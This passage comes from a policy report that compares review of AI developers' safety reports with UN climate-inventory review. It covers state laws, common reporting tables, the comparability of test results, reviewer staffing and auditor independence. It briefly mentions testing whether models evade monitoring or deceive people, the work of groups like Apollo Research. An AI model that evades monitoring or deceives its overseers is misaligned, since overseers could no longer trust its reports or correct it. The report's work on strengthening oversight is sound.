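| Office of Emergency Services | 2 ($618,000 a year) | Set up the channels for incident reports and risk summaries |
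| Department of Justice | 8 ($2.2 million in the first year) | Implement the law, which the attorney general enforces |
| Department of Technology | 1 | Review the law's definitions each year, assess risks to the state and coordinate with the other agencies |

The request for Cal OES describes setting up the channels but does not mention assessing what comes through them. The floor analysis had suggested that the office's costs might reach "the low millions of dollars annually".

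In August 2025, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) estimated that the Department of Justice would need eight staff, including lawyers, analysts and IT specialists. At that point, the bill would have made the attorney general responsible for collecting and reviewing incident reports. The legislature then gave that job to Cal OES, but the department's request stayed at eight. The department, which sues developers, would therefore get eight of the proposed staff, while Cal OES, which reads their filings, would get only two.

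Two people are few compared with the nine experts who spent a week in Lisbon on Portugal's report, but the main constraint may be expertise rather than time. If ten large developers each filed a summary every quarter, Cal OES would receive 40 a year, which two people could read comfortably. But to judge whether a developer has properly assessed the risk that a model will evade its monitoring, a reader needs to know how tests for that risk work and how they fail. Two generalists could confirm only that a summary had arrived and covered the right subjects.

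The post at the Department of Technology comes closest to technical expertise, but its main task is to advise the legislature on whether definitions such as "frontier model" need updating, with a first report due by January 2027. In doing so, the department must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered, a criterion useful for any later review. The threshold of 10^26 operations meets this criterion poorly as long as only the developer knows the total.

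California has twice considered requiring expert scrutiny of AI developers. SB 1047 would have made developers hire independent auditors. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, starting in 2030, to assess whether each developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, with a summary for the attorney general. In September 2025, the legislature dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million as part of a set of changes meant to satisfy opponents.

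### New York and the threat of federal override

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to align more closely with California's law. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These duties start on 1 January 2027, so there are no mandatory filings to judge yet.

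The amended law also creates an office for AI developers within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and requires the office to report every year. This could matter more than the shorter deadline, because a financial regulator is used to examining what companies tell it and asking for more, which is not a normal part of a disaster agency's work. It is not yet clear whether the office will employ people who can evaluate a safety test.

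Illinois has gone further with its annual independent audits. AEI describes the three states' laws as otherwise sharing their main elements, so a developer could in principle prepare much the same material for each.

Federal action could override all of these laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would displace conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 has remained in force. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) was still advising companies in July on how to comply.

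SB 53 provides for a possible federal standard. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Cal OES may recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict. A developer that follows the recognised rule also meets California's reporting duty, even if it sends no report to California. Recognition would spare developers duplicate paperwork, but Cal OES might no longer see the reports it is supposed to review.

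Overriding the state laws would harm review only if whatever replaced them were weaker. A federal agency could afford specialists more easily than three states each hiring their own, and the rule Commerce proposed in 2024 at least included follow-up questions. If Congress or the courts overrode the state laws without replacing them, the United States would return to voluntary disclosure.

### Which US regimes include expert review

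None of the American regimes in operation so far clearly includes expert review of the kind that countries undergo under the Paris Agreement.

| Regime | What happens to the report | Expert review? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal survey, 2024 | Commerce collected it in confidence | No public evidence of any |
| Proposed federal rule, 2024 | Officials would have asked questions and sought clarification | A limited form, but the rule never took effect |
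| California: framework and transparency report | The developer publishes it | No |
| California: incident report | Cal OES must review it | Review, but not necessarily by experts |
| California: summary of risk from internal use | Cal OES receives it | Not required |
| New York, from 2027 | A new office oversees developers | Possible, depending on staff and practice |
| Illinois | Independent auditors examine safety practices every year | Probably, depending on what auditors may see |

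California could move closer to expert review without passing another law. Ziosi and colleagues stress how much depends on the state's choices in implementing SB 53, and one of those choices is what "review" means. Cal OES could publish a list of points it expects incident reports to cover, and the law doesn't stop it from asking a developer to explain an unclear passage. It could also bring in specialists from universities or other agencies. Summaries of risk from internal use would be the hardest to share with them, because the office would have to show that an outside expert counted as "personnel" with a need to know.

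## Setting a common format and quality standard for AI reports

Reviewers of AI reports would need a detailed standard, which California's law leaves out. Climate negotiators created one for emissions by agreeing on five general principles and a set of tools that let reviewers check whether a report follows the principles. Most of the tools have some counterpart in AI, but several depend on features of emissions data that safety tests lack.

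### The five principles

A national inventory has to be transparent, accurate, consistent, complete and comparable (TACCC). The UNFCCC's *BTR Review Training* (2023), the course for climate reviewers, defines each principle and gives an example of a breach. The last column of the table shows what a similar breach might look like in an AI report.

| Principle | Requirement for an inventory | Climate example of a breach | Possible AI example |
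|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can understand how the country compiled it | No source for the amount of solid fuel used in the cement industry | A test score without the settings of the test |
| Accuracy | It neither overestimates nor underestimates emissions "so far as can be judged" | A mostly warm country uses the cropland factor for cool climates, 5 tonnes of carbon per hectare instead of 10 or 20 | A score from a model with its safeguards on, presented as its full ability |
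| Consistency | Differences between years reflect real changes | A simple method for lead production until 2000 and a better one afterwards | Training computation that includes fine-tuning this year but not last year |
| Completeness | It covers all relevant sources, gases and territory, and justifies any omissions | No estimate of nitrous oxide from pig manure for one year | No results for cyberattack tests, and no explanation |
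| Comparability | Readers can compare it with other countries' inventories | All emissions from steelmaking listed under energy, none under industry | The same test, run with web search by one developer and without it by another |

"Accuracy" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. Nobody knows a country's true emissions, so the country only has to remove every bias it can find.

AI developers would need a slightly different definition of "accurate", because errors in tests for dangerous abilities mostly understate what a model can do. A model may fail a test it could have passed if the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time, but it seldom passes a hard test by accident. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They note that readers often can't tell whether a low score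 reflects a weak model, weak testing or active safeguards. For such tests, "accurate" should therefore mean that the developer made every reasonable effort to get the model to succeed.

### Common tables and notation keys

Countries enter their figures in 49 common reporting tables and explain their methods in a separate inventory document. Every applicable cell must contain either a number or a notation key. According to the UNFCCC, reviewing inventories in any more detail than the national totals would be almost impossible without these tables.

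An AI table would work well for facts about a model, such as its release date, the chips used and the training computation. It would work less well for safety findings because they have no common unit. Countries can convert every greenhouse gas into carbon dioxide equivalent and add up the results, but no conversion factor turns a virology score into a hacking score, so the table could only list the two side by side.

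Notation keys would be easier to adopt. There are six of them, and each has a plausible use in AI.

| Key | Meaning in an inventory | Possible meaning in an AI report |
|---|---|---|
| NO (not occurring) | The activity does not take place in the country | The model lacks the feature, such as producing images |
| NE (not estimated) | Emissions may occur, but the country has not estimated them | The developer did not run the test or take the measurement |
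| NA (not applicable) | The activity takes place but does not emit this gas | The field makes no sense for this test |
| IE (included elsewhere) | The figure is under another heading | The result is in another document, with a reference |
| C (confidential) | The figure would reveal protected information | The details would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker |
| FX (flexibility) | A developing country is using a concession | A small developer is using a lighter duty |

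A blank under "cyberattack tests" could mean that the model is too weak to need them, that nobody ran them, or that the company withheld alarming results. With notation keys, the developer must commit to one explanation, which a reviewer can question and which may later prove false. Countries may not enter zero for a negligible amount either, because readers could mistake it for a very small number that the software has rounded.

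Two of the keys are open to abuse, and the climate rules limit both. A country may use "not estimated" for a source it considers insignificant only if the source's likely emissions are below 0.05 per cent of the national total or 500 kilotonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. All such sources together must stay below 0.1 per cent of the national total. An AI regulator could set a similar materiality threshold for training computation, so that developers need not count every small experiment. It could not set one for safety tests, because there is no total against which to measure a missing test's share.

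A country that marks an entry as confidential must explain why, say where in the totals it included the figure, and tell the reviewers which methods it used. McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for AI, in which the developer gives the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that party's statement in its own report.

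### Graded methods and the largest sources

Tiers of estimation methods, like those used for emissions, would also suit training computation. A developer might first estimate computation from the number of chips and how long they ran, and later count the operations actually performed.

For safety tests, the lowest tier might be an automatically marked set of questions, the next a set of laboratory tasks marked by experts, and the highest a controlled trial of whether people complete dangerous tasks better with the model than without it. Climate tiers are different ways of estimating the same quantity, so a higher tier should give a better estimate. These AI tiers would measure different things, because a question set tests how accurately a model answers, while a trial tests how much it helps people. A model could outscore experts on the questions and still be of little use to novices in a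 laboratory. An AI tier would therefore show how strong the evidence is, but results from different tiers could not replace one another.

Countries decide which sources need the better methods by ranking them from largest to smallest and adding up their shares until they reach 95 per cent of the total. The sources counted are called "key categories". In the UNFCCC's training example, nitrous oxide from road transport brings the running total to 94.8 per cent and the next source brings it to 95.3, so that next source is the last key category.

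Without a common unit, developers cannot rank risks in this way. A workable substitute would be to list the findings on which the decision to release the model depends. If a company released a model because it did poorly on a test of biological-weapons capabilities, that test would need the best available method, while a test that had no bearing on the decision could use the lowest-tier method. However, the developer would choose the list, and reviewers would have no formula for checking it, whereas they can recalculate a country's key categories from its own tables.

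### Uncertainty and recalculation

Countries give a single figure for each source and estimate its uncertainty separately. The statistics they use often lack error margins, so experts have to judge the uncertainty. The UNFCCC warns that such judgments are subjective.

AI developers can do better on one component of uncertainty, sampling error. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, standard statistics give a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, assuming the questions are a fair sample of their kind. This margin covers only the chance variation in which questions were chosen, not whether the testers drew out the model's full ability or whether the questions measure dangerous capabilities. Reporting a narrow margin for a badly run test could therefore mislead readers more than reporting none.

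When a country improves a method or corrects an error, it must also recalculate the figures for earlier years so that the trend stays accurate. It must explain the recalculation and show its effect on the trend. Suppose a developer reports 4 × 10^25 FLOP for training last year's model, excluding fine-tuning, and 6 × 10^25 FLOP for this year's, including it. Training computation seems to have grown by 50 per cent. If fine-tuning last year's model took 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the recalculated figure is 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the real growth is 25 per cent.

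Reviewers don't need to scrutinize every recalculation. The review rules for developed countries that preceded the Paris system directed teams to recalculations that changed one category by more than 2 per cent or the national total by more than 0.5 per cent, according to *QA/QC and verification reporting requirements* (Glade, 2019), a background paper for experienced reviewers.

Recalculation is harder for safety tests because tests become less useful over time. Methane emissions from 1990 are still worth estimating, but a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between new models, and a test whose questions have leaked into training data may produce inflated scores. Developers then switch to a harder test, and the new results can't be compared directly with the old ones. The best remedy is for the developer to run both the old and the new test on the same model. It could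 also run the new test on older models, if it can still run them. Because tests change every few months, a common table should specify which test conditions developers must record and leave the choice of tests open.

### The formats that already exist

The European Union has two standard documents, the Model Documentation Form and the Model Report. In the form, which is part of the Code of Practice, developers describe a model's design, training process, data, computing and energy use. The form has one rudimentary notation key, "N/A", which developers enter when they cannot estimate energy use because they lack information from a computing or hardware supplier. A climate reviewer would call this "not estimated". The form does not cover the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Developers report these, mostly as prose, in the Model Reports they send to the AI Office.

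The Commission's template for the public summary of training content has fixed headings for different sources of data. For websites, the developer lists the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content collected, which is similar to identifying key categories. Other fields are too coarse for comparison. Developers report the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so two models could have the same entry even if their amounts of training text differed almost ten-thousandfold.

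The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments agreed in 2023. Companies all answer the same questionnaire under seven headings, such as risk evaluation, security and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers. The answers mainly describe company practice, so a reader can learn that two companies both test for biological risks, but not which of their models is more dangerous.

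Researchers have developed more precise formats for test results. McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard is a checklist of 28 criteria, including the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the margin of error and the performance of human experts. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared database with a standard electronic record for each test run. The record marks unknown settings as missing rather than filling in a default value. Contributors cannot overwrite an accepted record, so they publish corrections openly, much as countries do with recalculations.

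| Format | What it covers | How it treats gaps | Can readers compare developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Design, training, computing and energy | A code for energy use only | Partly, since developers describe their own ways of measuring |
| EU training-content summary | Sources and amount of training data | Explanations in text | Only roughly |
| OECD framework | Company practices | Explanations in text | Hardly |
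| STREAM | Chemical and biological question tests | A third party's statement for secret details | Yes, if test conditions match |
| Every Eval Ever | Individual test results and settings | Missing settings shown as missing | Yes, if test conditions match |

None of these formats has the full set of tools used in climate reporting. The EU documents have legal backing but contain little of the detail on tests found in the research formats, which have no legal backing. The Commission could close part of the gap, because Article 53(5) of the AI Act empowers it to set methods for measuring computation and energy use so that developers' documentation is comparable and verifiable.

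### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores and ranks developers on how much they disclose. It doesn't set a reporting format, but it gives the best-known figures on whether AI reporting is improving. The first edition, in 2023, scored ten companies on 100 aspects of transparency, and the highest scores were between 47 and 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose by 21 points to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

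The index breaks the climate rule on consistency, so the dramatic-looking fall in its average score mixes changes in the indicators, in the group of companies and in what companies disclose. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* acknowledges the new criteria but still concludes that individual companies have become significantly less transparent. The added companies cannot explain why Meta's score, for example, fell from 60 to 31, but the new indicators might explain some of the drop. The researchers could settle the question by recalculating the companies' 2024 scores with the 2025 indicators.

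Comparisons within the 2025 edition are safer because it scored every company on the same indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four developers that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the other nine on "upstream" indicators, which cover how a company builds its model. Business customers may demand this information, but four companies are too few to be sure. A perfect score would show that a company had disclosed a lot, but not that its tests were good.

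### How far published test results can be compared

Test results are hard to compare even when developers use the same test. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, which scored 63.7 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in one report and 48.8 in another. The two groups of testers used different software to run the test.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published results and found that the records for 96.5 per cent of them lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of these settings on average and the developers supplied none. The database may have missed settings that a company published elsewhere, so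 the true figures are probably somewhat better, but readers would still have to search other documents for those settings.

Outside checks on the scores are also rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the combinations of model and test had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in about half of the 181 groups of results. Some of this difference is chance variation, which the comparison did not account for.

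Safety reports have the same weakness. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked reports on three leading models of spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. All three covered versions of a test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 gave human scores but no margins of error.

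The o3 report also shows how much test conditions matter. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 per cent. When the test's creators later ran their recommended version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Scores on the easier version had probably reached a ceiling that hid o3's improvement.

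Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria were each met, in full or in part, by at least one report, so some company already publishes most of the missing details. None of the reports gave full details of how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model, and none described what evidence would overturn the company's conclusions. These three reports were among the most detailed available, so the average report is surely less detailed.

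### One test, two developers

An invented example shows what a common table would add. Developers A and B use the same computer-marked test of 100 short virology questions, and their reports make A's model look far more dangerous than B's. A reports a score of 67 per cent and says its model clearly beats humans, who scored 40. B reports 45 per cent and says its model falls short of humans, who scored 60.

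According to the small print, the two tests differed in three ways. A gave its model five attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right, while B allowed one attempt. Only A's model could search the web. A compared its model with biology students who had no web access, while B used professional virologists who had web access.

The difference in attempts alone is enough to make the scores useless for comparison. A's model made 500 attempts and solved 67 questions at least once. If it got each of those right only once, it succeeded in 67 of 500 attempts, or 13 per cent. If it got them right every time, it succeeded in 335 of 500, or 67 per cent. B's 45 per cent lies between these extremes, so either model could be the better one. Suppose, for instance, that A's model had a 20 per cent chance of success on every attempt. Its chance of solving a question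 in five attempts would be:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 per cent

By the same calculation, a model with a 45 per cent chance of success on each attempt would score about 95 per cent under A's rules, which would put B's model well ahead.

No similar formula corrects for web search or for the choice of human experts, but a common table at least lets readers see the differences.

| Entry | Developer A | Developer B |
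|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during the test | Off | Off |
| Model score: one attempt, no web search | NE | 45% |
| Model score: one attempt, web search | NE | NE |
| Model score: any of five attempts, web search | 67% | NE |
| Margin of error | NE | 10 points either way |
| Human score: biology students, no web search | 40% | NE |
| Human score: virologists, web search | NE | 60% |
| Agreement between human graders | NA | NA |
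| Sample questions and answers | C, with a statement from a government institute | IE, in an annex |

No row contains a score for both models, so a reader can see that the headline figures are not comparable. The table also shows the easiest fix, which is for A to work out its one-attempt score with web search from its existing test logs, and for B to rerun the test with web search switched on. If the results were 38 per cent for A and 52 per cent for B, B's model would be ahead, and both models would score below the virologists. A's claim to have beaten humans depended on giving its model five attempts, while the students had one attempt and no web access.

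### Templates and box-ticking

Critics of fixed templates fear that companies will fill them in without learning anything. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which an organisation appears safe because it discloses information or meets formal metrics that do little for actual safety. Reuel and colleagues make the more practical objection that forms and checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work that teams have already done and have seldom been widely adopted. Their own system automatically fills in as much as possible from existing sources and shows readers the gaps without giving grades.

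The climate record partly supports the critics. Portugal's wrong notation keys led to a firmer finding than its loss of experienced staff. Countries have not always followed the rules on quality either. Glade found 97 problems with how countries checked their own inventories in 21 reviews from 2017. In more than half of the countries, the same problem had come up for at least three years running.

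But without fixed rules, Glade could hardly have counted the problems. Published AI test results follow no common format, and nearly all those Reuel and colleagues examined lacked at least one basic setting. Their argument about effort is also strongest for voluntary formats, which have to attract users. A regulator backed by a legal reporting duty can require a few fields, though it still has good reason to keep the number small.

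The climate system combines both approaches, with numbers in the tables and explanations in the inventory document. An AI report could likewise have a fixed core of perhaps a dozen entries for each important test, followed by free text. The core would cover the model version, the number of attempts, the tools, the safeguards, the margin of error and the human comparison. In the text, the developer would explain why it chose the test, what surprised the testers, whether anyone in the company disagreed with the conclusion, and what the result meant for the release. A template's designers cannot foresee these matters, and a developer that fills in the report only to comply will have least to say about them.

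Batzner and colleagues have a sensible rule for choosing core fields. They generally included a field only if an existing format or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing the score, and others could be expected to supply it in future. They also number each version of the format so they can add fields for new kinds of model without rewriting old records. A regulator that did the same could update the core every year and still compare unchanged fields across years.

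## Choosing, paying and protecting the reviewers

Someone with little training can check in an afternoon that a developer has filled in every field of a common table, but it takes someone who has run virology tests on models to judge whether a model failed one because it is weak or because the testers gave it one attempt and no web search. An AI regulator could look for such people in four places: its own staff, a roster of outside experts, independent evaluators who work inside the companies, and auditors hired by the developers.

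| Reviewer | Skill | Independence | Access | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Hard to recruit, because developers pay more | Strong, though some officials may hope for a job at a developer | Whatever the law allows | Official duties of confidentiality already apply |
| Outside experts on a roster | Covers many specialisms, for a few weeks at a time | Varies, since many experts have worked for developers or taken their money | Only what the regulator passes on | Each expert has to sign an agreement and handle files securely |
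| Evaluators inside a company | High, and grows as they learn the company's systems | Exposed, because the company can end the arrangement | The deepest of the four | The company has a say in what they publish |
| Auditors hired by the developer | Uneven, because few firms have done this work | Weakest, because the client chooses and pays | What the contract allows | The contract protects the client |

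The reviewers with the best access also most need the company's goodwill, so a regulator will probably have to combine several kinds of reviewer.

In the climate regime, governments nominate experts to a roster and the UN secretariat picks the team for each review from it, so a country cannot choose who reads its report. Two decades of these reviews have produced reasonable figures for how much work they take.

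### The workload of climate reviews

Pulles asked about 200 reviewers and UN staff how long their reviews took, and 46 replied. By their estimates, an in-country review took roughly 150 working days in total, and a centralized review took 83 days per country. These figures are recollections from a minority of the people involved, so they are only good for rough planning.

The review week takes six full days of everyone's time. Each expert also spends six or seven days preparing for a visit, compared with two days per country for a centralized review. The UN official who supports the team spends twelve days preparing for a visit and about twice as long finishing the report. Centralized reviews are cheaper partly because one larger team reviews three to five countries in the same week.

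During the years Pulles studied, the UN ran 40 to 44 reviews a year, about a fifth of them in the country. For 40 reviews, the arithmetic is:

8 × 150 + 32 × 83 = 3,856 working days

That fits Pulles's total of about 4,000 days a year. UN staff did about a quarter of the work.

The Paris Agreement extended expert review from about 40 developed countries to nearly every country in the world. In 2019 Hanle and colleagues estimated that if all of them submitted their first report on time, the UN would need about three times as many experts as in 2017–2018, and about 98 review officers instead of 25. Many of the people who had built the system were also close to retirement. Hanle and colleagues warned that without reform, the strain would become "debilitating" by 2025.

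Judging by the first round, the system has coped better than that, partly because many countries reported late and the secretariat spread the reviews over two years. UNFCCC's *Technical Reviews Advance Climate Transparency and Reporting Capacity* (2025) counted 29 reviews involving 225 experts in the first half of 2025, about eight experts per review. By the end of that year, more than 300 experts had taken part, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*.

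Money and experts' free time seem to be scarcer than trained people. Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025) reported that 1,700 experts had been certified by June 2025, several times the number who had taken part in a review by December. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025) mentions "increasing financial constraints", and in May 2026 the plans for the next reviews still depended on supplementary funds. UNFCCC also recorded that the lead reviewers wanted experts to take exams in more than one subject, presumably so that each could fill more than one gap in a team. An AI regulator should expect only some of the experts on its roster to be available in the week a developer releases a model.

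The secretariat has found several ways to save work. Jean's *Acquired experience and lessons learned from 2024 and 2025 reviews* describes choosing experts from the same region as the country under review to cut travel, and reviewing Burkina Faso, Malawi, Niger and Rwanda as a group. Reviewers also check progress towards the European Union's joint climate target once, rather than separately for each of its 27 members.

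The biggest saving came from the simplified reviews. UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2025) reports that secretariat staff covered 41 countries between April and August 2025 with a partly automated spreadsheet and no supplementary funding. The spreadsheet flagged, for example, sudden jumps between years and figures far outside the range other developed countries had reported. Most of the 33 governments that answered a survey were satisfied.

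This process produced 7,712 findings, or about 188 per country, and someone still has to decide which of them matter. Changes in notation keys accounted for 42 per cent of the findings. Three governments complained about duplicated work, particularly over recalculations they had already explained in their reports. A similar automated check would be a cheap first pass for AI reports, but it would not replace specialists.

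Reviewers may soon use software for more of the reading. In May 2026 the lead reviewers asked the secretariat to explore AI tools for assessing the inventory documents, if funding allowed. An AI regulator could also explore such tools, but it should avoid using a developer's own model to assess that developer's report.

### A staffing budget for AI reports

The climate figures allow a rough budget for AI. Suppose a regulator receives 25 full reports a year, which is about what ten developers would file if each released two or three major models.

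25 × 83 = 2,075 working days

25 × 150 = 3,750 working days

If each person works 200 days a year, the regulator needs about 10 to 19 full-time reviewers. If the work is divided as it is in climate reviews, about a quarter would be organising reviews and editing reports, and the rest would need specialists.

| Reports a year | Working days | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (the assumption above) | 2,075–3,750 | 10–19 |
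| 50 | 4,150–7,500 | 21–38 |
| 100 | 8,300–15,000 | 42–75 |

The number of reports could easily exceed 25. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests dozens of new models above the EU's compute threshold each year, and the six-monthly updates under the EU's Code of Practice would add to the total. A regulator could limit the workload by fully reviewing only the most capable models and giving the rest a simplified check.

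The number of days per report is uncertain too. AI reviews might be quicker because a developer's report covers one model, while a national inventory covers a whole economy over several decades. But climate reviewers have a detailed rulebook and standard tables, whereas the safety findings in a Model Report are mostly prose. The climate figures also cover only review, so rerunning a developer's tests to verify the results would cost extra.

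Reviewing 25 reports would take a quarter to half of the working time of the EU AI Office's safety staff, about 40 people who also have to handle incident reports, dialogues with developers and formal requests. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An office of that size could review 25 reports comfortably.

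The Office can also call on its Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts. If panel members did all the specialist work on 25 reports, each would have to spend 26 to 47 days a year on it. That is a lot to ask of people with other jobs, but the panel could reasonably cover subjects in which the Office has no specialist.

The United States has far fewer staff for this work. The two posts requested for Cal OES, which receives developers' confidential filings in California, would supply 400 working days a year, enough for two reviews at the slower of the two climate-review rates or four at the faster one. No federal agency has had mandatory reports of this kind to review since January 2025.

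Hiring more people will be difficult even with the money. Christoph notes that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models is even smaller than the AI Office's own team. Regulators in the EU, California and New York would compete for these evaluators with one another and with the developers. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws, so they could share one team if their confidentiality rules allowed it.

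### Paying experts without making them dependent

Climate reviewers normally work for their governments, which have to release them for reviews. Hanle and colleagues proposed paying reviewers from a common fund, at a total cost of about $4 million a year, with payment conditional on staying until the final report is complete. They also proposed letting individuals, intergovernmental organisations and observer groups nominate reviewers, as well as governments. Each candidate would have to show relevant qualifications, pass exams and agree to a minimum number of reviews. The secretariat now uses service agreements and a code of practice for reviewers.

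An AI regulator could copy most of this, but it would have trouble finding equivalents of the climate reviewers, many of whom compile inventories for their own countries. The closest equivalent would be someone who tests models for a rival developer, such as an OpenAI employee reviewing Google. That person would be highly skilled, but would also see a competitor's secrets and could gain from finding fault with its work. That leaves academics, nonprofit evaluators and former employees, though former employees may still own shares in their old company.

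A roster would need rules on conflicts of interest. Experts could declare shareholdings, research funding and job offers, and decline to review companies they recently worked for. American bank supervision also restricts moves in the other direction, generally barring senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they examined for a year after they leave the supervisor. Strict rules shrink an already small pool of experts, so a regulator may sometimes have to pair an expert who has a declared interest with one who has none.

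Developers could pay for the review through a fee, as long as the regulator collected it and chose the experts. At an assumed rate of $1,500 a day, a review of 83 to 150 days would cost about $125,000 to $225,000. California counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and $225,000 is less than 0.05 per cent of that threshold.

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire an environmental auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. Each plant picked and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One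 group kept the old system, and the other got a package of changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers measured some of the same pollutants again to check the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so a lack of skill does not explain the false reports under the old system.

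Emissions from plants in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest reduction relative to the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

The Gujarat results are strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own reviewers. They are directly relevant to mandatory audits like those Illinois has introduced and California considered. The result on honest reporting should carry over to AI better than the result on pollution, because Gujarat's regulator could punish plants and a facilitative reviewer cannot punish developers. But a developer that faces no penalty also has less reason to want a false report from its auditor.

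Some of the package would be harder to apply to AI. Random assignment works best with many auditors, but only a handful of groups may be able to assess a leading model, so developers would meet the same reviewers repeatedly. Central payment would still help, because reviewers could not lose a client's fee by writing an unwelcome report. Re-checks would be feasible too. A second team could repeat, say, one in five of the tests the first team had examined, provided it had access to the same version of the model. Duflo and her colleagues introduced several changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, and a regulator that adopted only the cheapest should not expect the full effect.

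### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company could check its reports against the full test records. Two developers began arrangements of this kind in autumn 2026.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The other groups are Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive people; Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings; and Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave.

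| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Groups publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

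Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic likened the METR staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks. METR's staff have similar daily access but less independence. A bank examiner works for a public authority with legal powers, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them. Evaluators who want to stay may soften a criticism without anyone telling them to, and readers cannot detect this by looking for redactions.

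Publication rules matter because even a short redaction can remove the most important number in a report, and even a short delay can postpone a critical report until after the model's release. A regulator could reduce both risks by asking for the unredacted report in confidence. The EU is well placed to do this because developers that follow the Code already attach outside evaluators' reports to the Model Report they send the AI Office. In the public version, evaluators could state how many passages the company removed and whether the missing material would change their conclusions. An agreed limit on delays would also help.

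Placing evaluators in companies takes many more people than reading reports does. METR's six staff, working full time at one company, would supply 1,200 working days a year, enough for eight to fourteen climate-style reviews. Doing the same at ten developers would take 60 people. The arrangement therefore makes most sense at the few companies with the most capable models, while officials and roster experts read every developer's reports.

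### Candour and the OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators with access to the records still depend on employees to tell them which records matter. A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can do that.

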